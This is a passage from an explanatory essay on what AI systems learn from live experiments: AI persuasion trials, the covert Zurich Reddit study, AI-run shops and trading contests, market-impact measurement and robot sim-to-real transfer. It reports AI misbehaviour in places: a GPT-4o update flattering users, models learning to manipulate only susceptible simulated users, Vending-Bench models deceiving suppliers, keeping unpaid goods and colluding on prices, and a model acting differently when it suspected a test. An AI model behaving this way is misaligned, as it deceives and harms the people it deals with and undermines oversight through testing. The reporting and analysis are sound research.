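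The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, the top tournament performers by 7.2 and the ordinary workers by 4.7. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, moved them by 6.9.

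The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. But the limits changed the length, speed and content of the replies at once, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each mattered.

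In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. People might be much harder to persuade with more than £1 at stake.

A strategy that changes people's views doesn't necessarily change what they do. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the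 strategies.

In another experiment in the same study, which tested 15 versions of the AI, the correlation between a version's effect on people's views and its effect on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Still, anyone who chooses a strategy by its effect on views could make the same kind of mistake as the doctors who judged heart drugs by their effect on heartbeats.

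### How much practice the AI systems had

These results seem to count against the idea that an AI must practise on live people to become persuasive. In the contests with human experts, the researchers used publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and steered them only with written instructions. AI companies train such models on huge amounts of text, then train them further, partly on judgements of which answers are better. These judgements give a model plenty of evidence about what people like, but people can prefer an answer without being persuaded by it. However, the companies don't publish enough about their training to rule out more direct practice at persuasion.

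The models in the later contests also benefited from earlier experiments on people, so they didn't have to discover the best strategy themselves. The instruction to use lots of facts came from research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that 19 models in that research talked to more than 76,000 participants about over 700 political issues.

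Some evidence suggests that practice could make AI systems even more persuasive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that extra training for persuasion helped more than using a bigger model in the AISI research. AISI doesn't let the researchers share most transcripts from the expert contests, partly because someone could use them, together with the measured changes in opinion, to train a more persuasive model.

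Feedback helped the human debaters surprisingly little. Forty-three of them spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they did one point better, which could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence about how much practice would help an AI, because an AI could learn from far more conversations than a debater can.

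### Persuading people who aren't listening

The economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that we can learn much about real-world persuasion from the experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), he points out that American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns, which found that none of the five it described had reached many real people.

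The election results are weak evidence because many other things also affected the vote. If the advertisements had gained the Republicans one point in a bad year, nobody could tell from the totals. Advertisements also differ from the conversations that the experiments tested. The evidence on foreign campaigns covers only those that OpenAI caught, and the company's first report dates from 2024, when models were weaker.

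Tadepalli's evidence on text messages is more useful. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 voters targeted. In experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections, about one in ten participants changed their stated voting intention, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If the long conversations worked equally well, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes per 100,000 voters. Even a very persuasive chatbot would have no visible effect on the polls if so few people talked to it.

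In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it, because a voter has to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. In their experiments, older Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns can't easily get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot. Simon also thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to win an argument.

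Companies that run popular chatbots don't have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to start conversations with chatbots every week, some about politics. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI systems that control a platform, so his argument gives little reassurance about a company, or a misaligned AI, that already has people's attention.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional. This estimate covers many more skills than winning an argument, including building relationships and inventing ideologies, so it is consistent with AI beating experts in short text conversations.

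A paid study can measure how much an argument persuades someone who has agreed to listen, but not whether they would otherwise have opened the message. Campaigns' records can often supply the open rate without a new trial. But records alone can't show how many votes a chatbot changed, because people who reply to political messages probably differ from those who don't. Measuring that requires contacting voters at random.

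To reliably detect a gain of 25 votes per 100,000, a campaign would need more than 60 million voters in each group of such a trial. It would need far fewer if it waited for replies and then gave a random half of the repliers a neutral conversation. If all 25 extra votes came from the 1,700 people per 100,000 who replied, about 18,000 repliers per group would be enough, assuming the campaign could find out how they voted. Only field trials can show how people respond when rival chatbots contact them in the same week, or when they talk to the same chatbot every day for a year.

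### Consent and covert experiments

Researchers who experiment on people normally need their informed consent. This means people agree to take part after learning what the study involves and what could go wrong, and they can stop whenever they like. If the researchers have to withhold something, they debrief participants afterwards by explaining what happened and correcting anything false. In the contests with human experts, participants consented to the study but didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the petition study, the researchers debriefed everyone.

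Telling people too much before a persuasion experiment can change its result. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings on about 3,200 Americans before they talked to a persuasive AI, and the warnings cut the AI's effect by a little under half. But Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human. Researchers can probably tell people they are talking to an AI without spoiling the experiment, even if a detailed warning about the AI's aims would spoil it.

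From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview without users' consent. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. For some comments, a language model first guessed personal details such as the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. Linch reports that the AI's invented identities included a rape victim and a counsellor for abuse victims. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users learned of the experiment only after it had ended. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the results, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

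The AI accounts did better than 98% of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test, raters scored arguments of the same kind and placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. Linch compares the two results and suggests that laboratory tests underestimate AI persuasion. The comparison is weak because the OpenAI raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed. Chen and colleagues had criticised an OpenAI test for using this measure, since how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how many minds it changes.

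The Zurich researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people didn't know about it. That is a good reason for a field trial, but it doesn't justify running one without permission. They could have asked the moderators and recruited forum members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, which would have made the results less precise. No version of the experiment needed the invented rape victim. The forum's users had invited other people to argue with them, but they hadn't agreed to be research subjects, and people who only read the threads hadn't agreed to anything.

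### When users reward flattery

Companies experiment on far more people than universities do. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and praised bad ideas. In widely shared examples, it applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that this had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

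More live tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the tests measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. Silver and Sutton's proposal to let user feedback guide an agent's rewards would have the same weakness unless the feedback also reflected harm that appears later.

Training on user feedback can also lead a model to treat some users much worse than others. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment put no one at risk, but it couldn't measure how often real users would reward manipulation.

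This kind of harm would hardly change an average satisfaction score, and reviewers who read conversations might miss it too. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model manipulates all of them, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 users includes none of them. With 150 users, the chance is about 5%. Testers who deliberately look for vulnerable users would find the problem sooner, but they would then have to protect those users from the model they are testing.

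### Why a changed mind can't simply be reset

OpenAI couldn't undo any effect the GPT-4o update had on users' beliefs by restoring the earlier version. A debriefing can tell participants which claims were false. But people often keep a conclusion after learning that one of the reasons for it was wrong, and they may not remember which reasons persuaded them.

Debriefing is even harder when the AI makes dozens of claims, as it did in the contests with human experts. Those participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader had made things up. The researchers would have to check each conversation separately to correct every mistake. If they only told participants that some claims may have been false, participants would have to work out which ones.

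Most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations when they offered people another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. But before the effect fades, someone may vote, give money, stop taking medication, or pass a false claim on to friends whom no debriefing will reach.

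Researchers can reduce the harm by choosing what the AI argues for. If it persuades people to give a few pence to Save the Children, they have little to regret, even if the effect never wears off.

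## Learning how a market responds

An exchange keeps much better records of how people react than any persuader could. It records the price, size and time of every trade, and these records often go back decades. An AI trader can learn a lot from them alone, but not what will happen when it sends an order of its own.

### What price records leave out

Suppose an agent wants to know what it would have paid yesterday for 100,000 shares. Exchanges keep an order book, the list of offers nobody has accepted yet. If the book showed 20,000 shares on sale at $50.00, 30,000 at $50.05 and 50,000 at $50.10, buying them all at once would have cost an average of $50.065 per share. The book doesn't show what would have happened next. Other sellers might have withdrawn their offers, or the higher price might have attracted new sellers.

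The agent could look for similar orders by other people, but public data rarely identify the buyer, so one large order can look like 50 small ones. It is also hard to tell whether an order moved the price. If a fund buys because it expects good news, the price might have risen without its order, just as a salesman's keen customers might have bought without a discount.

Patterns also weaken once traders exploit them. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff re-examined 97 variables that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Profits from trading on these variables were 26% lower after the period each study covered, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the first drop probably occurred because the original results were partly luck. The further drop suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them.

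### Knowledge that is scattered or doesn't exist yet

Friedrich Hayek, on whom Reed draws, gave the classic argument that nobody can collect this knowledge in advance. His 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued against central planners that the facts they need are scattered among millions of people, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and users buy less, even if they never hear about the mine. Hayek later added that people discover new facts through competition, such as what customers will pay for a new product, which is Reed's example.

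The economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that computers could do the planner's calculations. Companies now also record much of what Hayek's shipper knew, in databases of cargo, stock levels and payments. But I think the best reply comes from Hayek's own example, in which the tin users only have to look at the price. Other people's trading has already produced most of the knowledge an agent needs, and the agent can get it by watching. Under Hayek's argument, the agent has to act only to learn how people would respond to an offer that nobody has made, such as a new product or an unusually large order.

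In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy. Economists had measured how inflation and unemployment moved together and used the pattern to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the pattern depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy would change those expectations and the pattern might disappear.

The same can happen to a trader. Suppose a share price dips every afternoon because a pension fund sells at three o'clock. An agent that buys 100 shares in the dip can profit from it. But if the agent tries to buy everything the fund sells, its own buying removes the dip. Past price records, though accurate, don't show this effect because the agent wasn't trading when they were made.

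Lucas's critique applies less to small changes, since nobody revises their expectations because of a 100-share order. For larger changes, economists build structural models. They try to estimate things that a new policy leaves alone, such as what people want and what they can afford, and use those estimates to predict how the same people would behave under the new policy. If those things change too, the predictions fail.

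Order-book simulators have the same problem. The simplest ones replay old orders while the agent trades against them, so the recorded orders don't respond to what the agent does. Others contain artificial traders that react to the agent. Developers tune these traders until the simulated prices look realistic, but different rules for reacting can produce equally realistic prices.

A natural experiment avoids some of this guesswork. When a company joins the S&P 500 index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares, whatever they think of the company. Andrei Shleifer found in 1986 that such shares rose by nearly 3% on the announcement. Anyone could use this to learn how a price responds to large purchases without buying a share. But Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon later found that the rise had shrunk from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s.

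### What it costs to measure market impact

Market impact is the average amount by which an order moves the price. For large orders it roughly follows the square-root law:

impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume).

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and c is a constant near 1. If c is 1 and volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, and an order for 10% moves it by 0.63%.

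The agent can't see either effect in a single trade, because the price would typically have moved by about 2% that day anyway. Averaging over n trades reduces this noise to 2%/√n. An effect of 0.2% equals two standard errors after 400 trades, and an effect of 0.63% does after 40. Even then, noise will hide the effect about half the time, and reducing that to one time in five takes about twice as many trades.

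The agent trades four days' volume in total, whether it places 400 orders of 1% of a day's volume or 40 orders of 10%. In a stock that trades $100 million a day, that is $400 million. If the agent paid the full impact on every share, the small orders would cost it $0.8 million and the large ones $2.5 million. An agent that fills each order gradually pays about two thirds of these amounts, because the early shares are cheaper. In both cases the small orders cost about a third as much as the large ones, but at one order a day they take about 19 months instead of two, and the market may have changed by then.

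The agent could save time by trading faster. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), impact doesn't depend on how long an order takes to fill. The noise is half as large over a quarter of a day as over a full day, so 100 small orders would be enough. This must have a limit, because an order for 10% of a day's volume would exhaust most order books if it arrived all at once.

The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent of the agent's orders. If the agent buys when it expects the price to rise, and its forecasts are good, it will credit its orders with price rises that would have happened anyway. It can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, which also tends to keep it from building up a huge holding. The last assumption, that nobody reacts to the experiment, is harder to satisfy. After a hundred similar orders, other traders may spot the pattern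 and start buying ahead of the agent.

Someone with the right records can replace much of this experiment with data on other people's trades. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used confidential data that linked every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years to the account that sent it. Under the square-root law, price impact grows with order size to the power of 0.5. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for small samples.

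The constant was less certain. It averaged 0.84 when Sato and Kanazawa grouped orders by stock and 1.5 when they grouped them by trader. At 0.84 the agent would need about 565 small trades instead of 400, and at 1.5 only about 180. So the agent could take the shape of the curve from the Tokyo data, but it would still have to measure its own constant.

The agent couldn't establish the shape of the impact curve from its own small trades. A 1% order gives it one point on the curve, and a straight line from zero through that point predicts an impact of 2% for a 10% order, over three times what the square-root law predicts. It could add orders of 0.5%, but the line predicts an impact of 0.10% for these and the law 0.14%, and it would take more than 9,000 trades to tell the two apart. Even a perfect fit to small orders might not hold for large ones, because Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to follow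 a straight line for very small orders and the square root only for large ones. Very large orders may also exhaust the order book or alert other traders.

### Shops run by AI agents

Shopkeepers also have to predict how people will respond, and AI agents have now run both simulated and real shops. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a language model manages a simulated vending machine. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as its wholesaler.

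The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. Customers talked it into discounts, and after announcing an end to discount codes, it was offering them again within days. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a drink that costs $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind.

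Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers newer models with better tools, which always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with losses mostly disappeared, but it is hard to say which change helped because so many happened at once, and the staff had also grown tired of haggling. Customers still found weaknesses. Claude was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that such contracts are illegal; US law has banned them since 1958. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing one of the machines talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

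These trials improved the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the second version drew on real deployments and added dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. All three models in the title deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might stop delivering or go to court, so a simulation without those consequences would make cheating look more profitable than it is.

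The real shops of 2026 have done much worse. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months Luna had $60,000 left, and Slashdot quotes a visitor who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. If Luna pays the rent from the $100,000, five months' rent of $37,500 explains most of the $40,000 loss.

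Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). By November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the café took in no more than it spent on running the AI model (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

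The most important thing the simulation left out seems to be the possibility that hardly anyone comes. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, quotes one of the tested models, Claude Fable 5.2, repeating from the paper about the simulation that every product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. A simulated shopkeeper therefore has to find good prices for customers who already exist, while Luna and Mona had to attract them. Luna and Mona's results are still weak evidence about how good AI is at business, because nobody ran the same shops with human managers, and plenty of new cafés run by people lose money too.

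Another problem with simulations is that a model that recognises one could behave quite differently in a real shop. Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was taking a test. 新智元 reports that the model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth, though its suspicion may not have caused the timid trading.

Simulated competitors can at least react to each other. In a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The three models that Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude. An agent that had learned to expect price-fixing from the earlier contest would have misjudged the models tested in September.

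Researchers can also rerun a market made up of AI agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings without asking the employees to approve any deal. The company ran four versions of the market side by side and exchanged goods in only one. Unlike price records, this design shows how the same market would have turned out with different traders, at least when software makes every decision.

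### Trading contests

In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 for just over two weeks in late 2025. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost between 42% and 59%, with GPT-5 in last place. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. By ForkLog's figures, the models' combined $60,000 fell to about $42,300.

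ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that in the next season, which ended in December 2025, a version of Grok made an average of 12% over two weeks and a profit in all four competitions. That isn't much evidence of skill, because an account that typically swings by 3% a day will gain or lose around 11% over two weeks by chance. Four competitions over the same two weeks are also weaker evidence than four held at different times, because the same market movements can affect all of them.

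The contests also provide very little evidence of how markets respond, because a $10,000 account is far too small to move the price of a major cryptocurrency noticeably. The models would have had much the same results with imaginary money, apart from fees and small differences in the prices they got.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares for 45 minutes in orders large enough to affect the market. The firm lost more than $460 million. A trading agent that explores could fail in the same way, although Knight wasn't experimenting. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the firm.

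1. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete, and nobody tested it again.
2. In July 2012 Knight installed new software, which reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. A technician forgot to copy the software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.
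3. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. When trading began, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on the old function. It kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled.

Customers had placed 212 orders, but Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. While trying to fix the problem, its engineers removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

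The trades moved the market against Knight. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts a 10% move only for an order worth 25 days' volume. These stocks may well have been more volatile, and some may rarely trade, so this doesn't refute the law. But nobody would have been able to predict these price changes from a series of small test orders.

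Knight had installed the software on a few servers at a time over several days. This didn't help, because the orders that used the switch didn't start until 1 August. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

### What the usual safeguards catch

A position limit caps how much a trader may hold. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it relied on people to notice when the account went over. The firm added an average of about $2.5 million of positions per second that morning, so a limit that automatically blocked new orders could have stopped the router almost at once. The limit would have had to count purchases and short sales separately, because the two largely cancelled out, leaving a net position of only $350 million. A position limit doesn't catch a program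 that buys and sells the same shares over and over, losing a little each time.

Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and they pause a single stock if its price stays too far from its recent average. These halts give people time to find a fault and limit the harm to other traders. But they don't stop a program that loses money across many stocks without moving any of their prices far. A halt also prevents the trader from closing its position until trading resumes.

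The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would have been a simpler fix than either safeguard, and it requires no prediction of how the market will respond.

In paper trading, a program receives live prices but its orders go to an imaginary account. Such a test can reveal programming errors and bad forecasts at no risk to the market. Paper trading would have revealed Knight's error only if the test had included the eighth server or an exact copy of it, because the other seven were working.

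Paper trading can't show market impact, because no one else sees the orders. Suppose a program expects to earn 0.3% per trade by buying 10% of a day's volume. It would make money on paper, but in the market, under the assumptions used earlier, it would pay an average of 0.42% extra for its shares, which is more than the expected gain even before any cost of selling. Small live orders wouldn't reveal this either. At 1% of volume the extra cost is only about 0.13%, so the program would still look profitable.

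## Learning to handle physical objects

A wooden block, unlike a market, doesn't change its behaviour because a robot has been practising on it. If the robot drops the block, someone can put it back and the next attempt starts from nearly the same place. Real practice is therefore fairly easy to repeat, but reinforcement learning can need millions of attempts, which would take a real robot years. So engineers try to do as much of the practice as possible in simulators.

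### Why walking transfers better than handling

Figure says its robot's walking skill transferred successfully partly because it trained thousands of virtual robots with different physical properties. Another robotics company, Skild, trained a four-legged robot's controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years. According to Understanding AI, the controller kept the robot moving even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

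Walking also seems to transfer better because a walking robot usually has some margin for error and can correct a bad step with the next one, whereas a robot that handles objects often has neither advantage. The floor staying still can't be the whole reason, because a walking robot's feet also gain and lose contact with the floor at every step.

Suppose two fingertips hold a half-kilogram jar, which weighs 4.9 newtons, by pressing on it with 5 newtons each. Friction can support a weight of up to 2 × 5 newtons × the friction coefficient. That is 5.0 newtons if the coefficient is 0.50, which is enough to hold the jar, but only 4.5 newtons if it is 0.45, so the jar falls. A 10% error in the coefficient reverses the outcome, and a little moisture can change friction by more than that.

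Contact forces are also zero until two surfaces touch, and then they rise steeply. If a hard surface has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, pressing a tenth of a millimetre further adds 10 newtons. Most simulators treat objects as rigid and simplify their shapes to save computing time, so they handle cloth and food particularly badly. If the object slips early on, it may end up in a position the policy never practised with, and the errors build up from there, as in the simulation lemma.

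Drone racing involves no contact with objects. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a drone that beat the times of three former human world champions in 2025. Its controller learned in a simulator with no images. On the real drone, a separate network estimates position and speed from the camera picture, so the controller does not have to deal with the difference between simulated and real pictures.

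The hammering example is weaker evidence for a sim-to-real gap than it looks, because it comes from a 2017 study that Aravind Rajeswaran, Vikash Kumar and colleagues ran entirely in simulation. When they rewarded a virtual hand only for driving in the nail, it never learned to do so, because random movements almost never succeed. With extra rewards for steps along the way, it learned in 50 hours of simulated practice but used an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and had better technique.

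The study therefore shows that hammering is hard to discover by trial and error, even when the robot is tested in the same simulator it trained in. Understanding AI says the awkward grip probably wouldn't work in real life, because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. That is plausible, but studies that ran simulator-trained policies on real robot hands provide better evidence.

### Making a simulator good enough

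One way to narrow the gap is to measure the robot. ByteDance's robot hand had no sensors for torque, the turning force at each joint, while the simulation gave exact values for it. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (Dong, Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the researchers pressed on each real fingertip and recorded the motor current and the contact force. They applied the same range of forces in simulation and recorded the torque. Current and torque both rose linearly with force, so the researchers rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and used the real current in place of the simulated torque. This calibration is also real-world exploration, but pressing on a fingertip is a very safe form of it.

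Measurement doesn't help much with properties that vary from one object to the next. Engineers handle those by domain randomisation, training the policy in many simulated worlds with different physics. If the jar's friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.9 during training, the policy will learn to press with at least 8.2 newtons, because that is enough even in the most slippery case. The policy then doesn't need the coefficient as an input. ByteDance's researchers varied the friction and bounciness of objects, and in every practice run they also changed the strength of the simulated motors and the amount of play in the gears.

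A grip that is safe for every jar may crush a paper cup. Randomisation also covers only the variations somebody thought to include. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the technology chief of Fauna Robotics recalls that the company's robot could walk on almost any surface but tripped on an extremely high-friction carpet, and that the company responded by buying a lot of carpets.

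The Allen Institute for AI tested how well a model can learn to handle objects through variety in its training data alone. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 different environments. The model trained on this data could control a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate. But the researchers used only rigid and jointed objects, and they describe tight insertions, cloth, rope, food and liquids as open challenges.

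A hand with a sense of touch can hold the paper cup gently and tighten its grip only if the cup starts to slip. To learn this in simulation, it needs simulated touch readings that resemble those from its real sensors. *Beyond Binary* (Pan, Coros and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of representing touch. The policies, trained entirely in simulation, controlled a real four-fingered hand that had to push pegs of six shapes into matching holes without seeing them. Each policy made ten attempts per shape.

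| What the policy could feel | Success rate | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions only | 43% | 4.7 seconds |
| Whether each sensor patch was touching something | 53% | 10.2 seconds |
| Raw readings from every sensor point | 48% | 10.9 seconds |
| One force and one location per patch | 78% | 10.3 seconds |
| Human expert, for comparison | 100% | 2.0 seconds |

The raw readings contain the most information but were hardly better than no touch data, probably because the simulator reproduced them badly. Summarising each patch as a single force at a single point kept the information that the simulator reproduced fairly accurately. Pan and colleagues also discarded sideways forces because the simulator estimated them unreliably. The summary helped most when the peg started in an unfamiliar position, where the success rate was 63%, compared with 17% for joint positions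 alone.

The same hand also had to balance a ball on a plate held up by its fingertips. It kept the ball on for an average of 4.6 seconds with the summarised touch, compared with 1.4 seconds without touch and 9.4 for a person. The researchers found it hard to simulate the uneven friction and play in the hand's joints, which matter a lot when the fingers must react quickly.

ByteDance's researchers used a similar summary for a five-fingered hand that turned a cube 90 degrees at a time. In ten real-world trials, the hand averaged 25.1 successful turns in a row, compared with 1.1 without touch. The runs ranged from 8 to 55 turns. A sensor inside the cube measured its orientation. Ordinary objects don't have such a sensor, and without it the average fell to 11.2.

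These results show that skills that rely on touch can transfer from simulation without any practice on the real task, but preparing the simulator took a lot of work, even for one hand and a narrow set of tasks.

Another approach is to build the simulation around a single real success. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *ConCent*, used this to teach a robot to fit a 40-millimetre block into a 42-millimetre hole:

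1. A depth camera recorded one real demonstration.
2. The researchers represented the objects in the simulator as clusters of small spheres. They replayed the robot's recorded movements and adjusted the spheres until the simulated block moved more like the real one.
3. The replay showed which surfaces touched and in what order.
4. A policy then practised in simulation and earned rewards for making the same contacts in the same order, from varied starting positions.
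5. A second model learned to do the same from realistic camera images, so that it could control the real robot.

The reward for matching contacts was meant to stop the policy from exploiting contacts that work only in the simulator. With both this reward and the adjusted shapes, the real robot succeeded in 16 of 20 insertions, compared with 6 of 20 with neither. With the reward but unadjusted shapes, it succeeded in only 4, so the reward didn't help when the simulator modeled contacts inaccurately.

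Adjusting the simulator reduced its average error in the block's position only from 13.1 to 9.1 millimetres, which is still much larger than the gap around the block. A simulator can apparently still be useful if it gets the important contacts right relative to each other. But this was one task with one rigid block, and the method needed someone to perform the task successfully in the real world first.

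### Practising on the real robot

Sometimes it is easier to skip the simulator. HIL-SERL, a method by Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu and colleagues, lets a robot learn by trial and error while a person watches and takes over when it gets into trouble. People first record some demonstrations. During training, the robot draws half its examples from human actions and half from its own attempts, and it reuses old attempts many times. The person corrects it often at first and less as it improves. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on tasks such as fitting parts to a computer's motherboard. On average, the robot succeeded about twice as often as with the other methods they tested, including imitation learning, and completed tasks 1.8 times as fast.

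A policy that learns this quickly may depend on what the training setup looked like. Kowalski, Li and Lee (2026), in *VE2VF*, trained a robot with HIL-SERL to insert a peg and an Ethernet plug and to fit a gear. The robot succeeded in all 30 tests on those tasks, but in only 18 of 30 with screws and a tool nearby. On a different board with eight other tasks, it failed all 80 tests.

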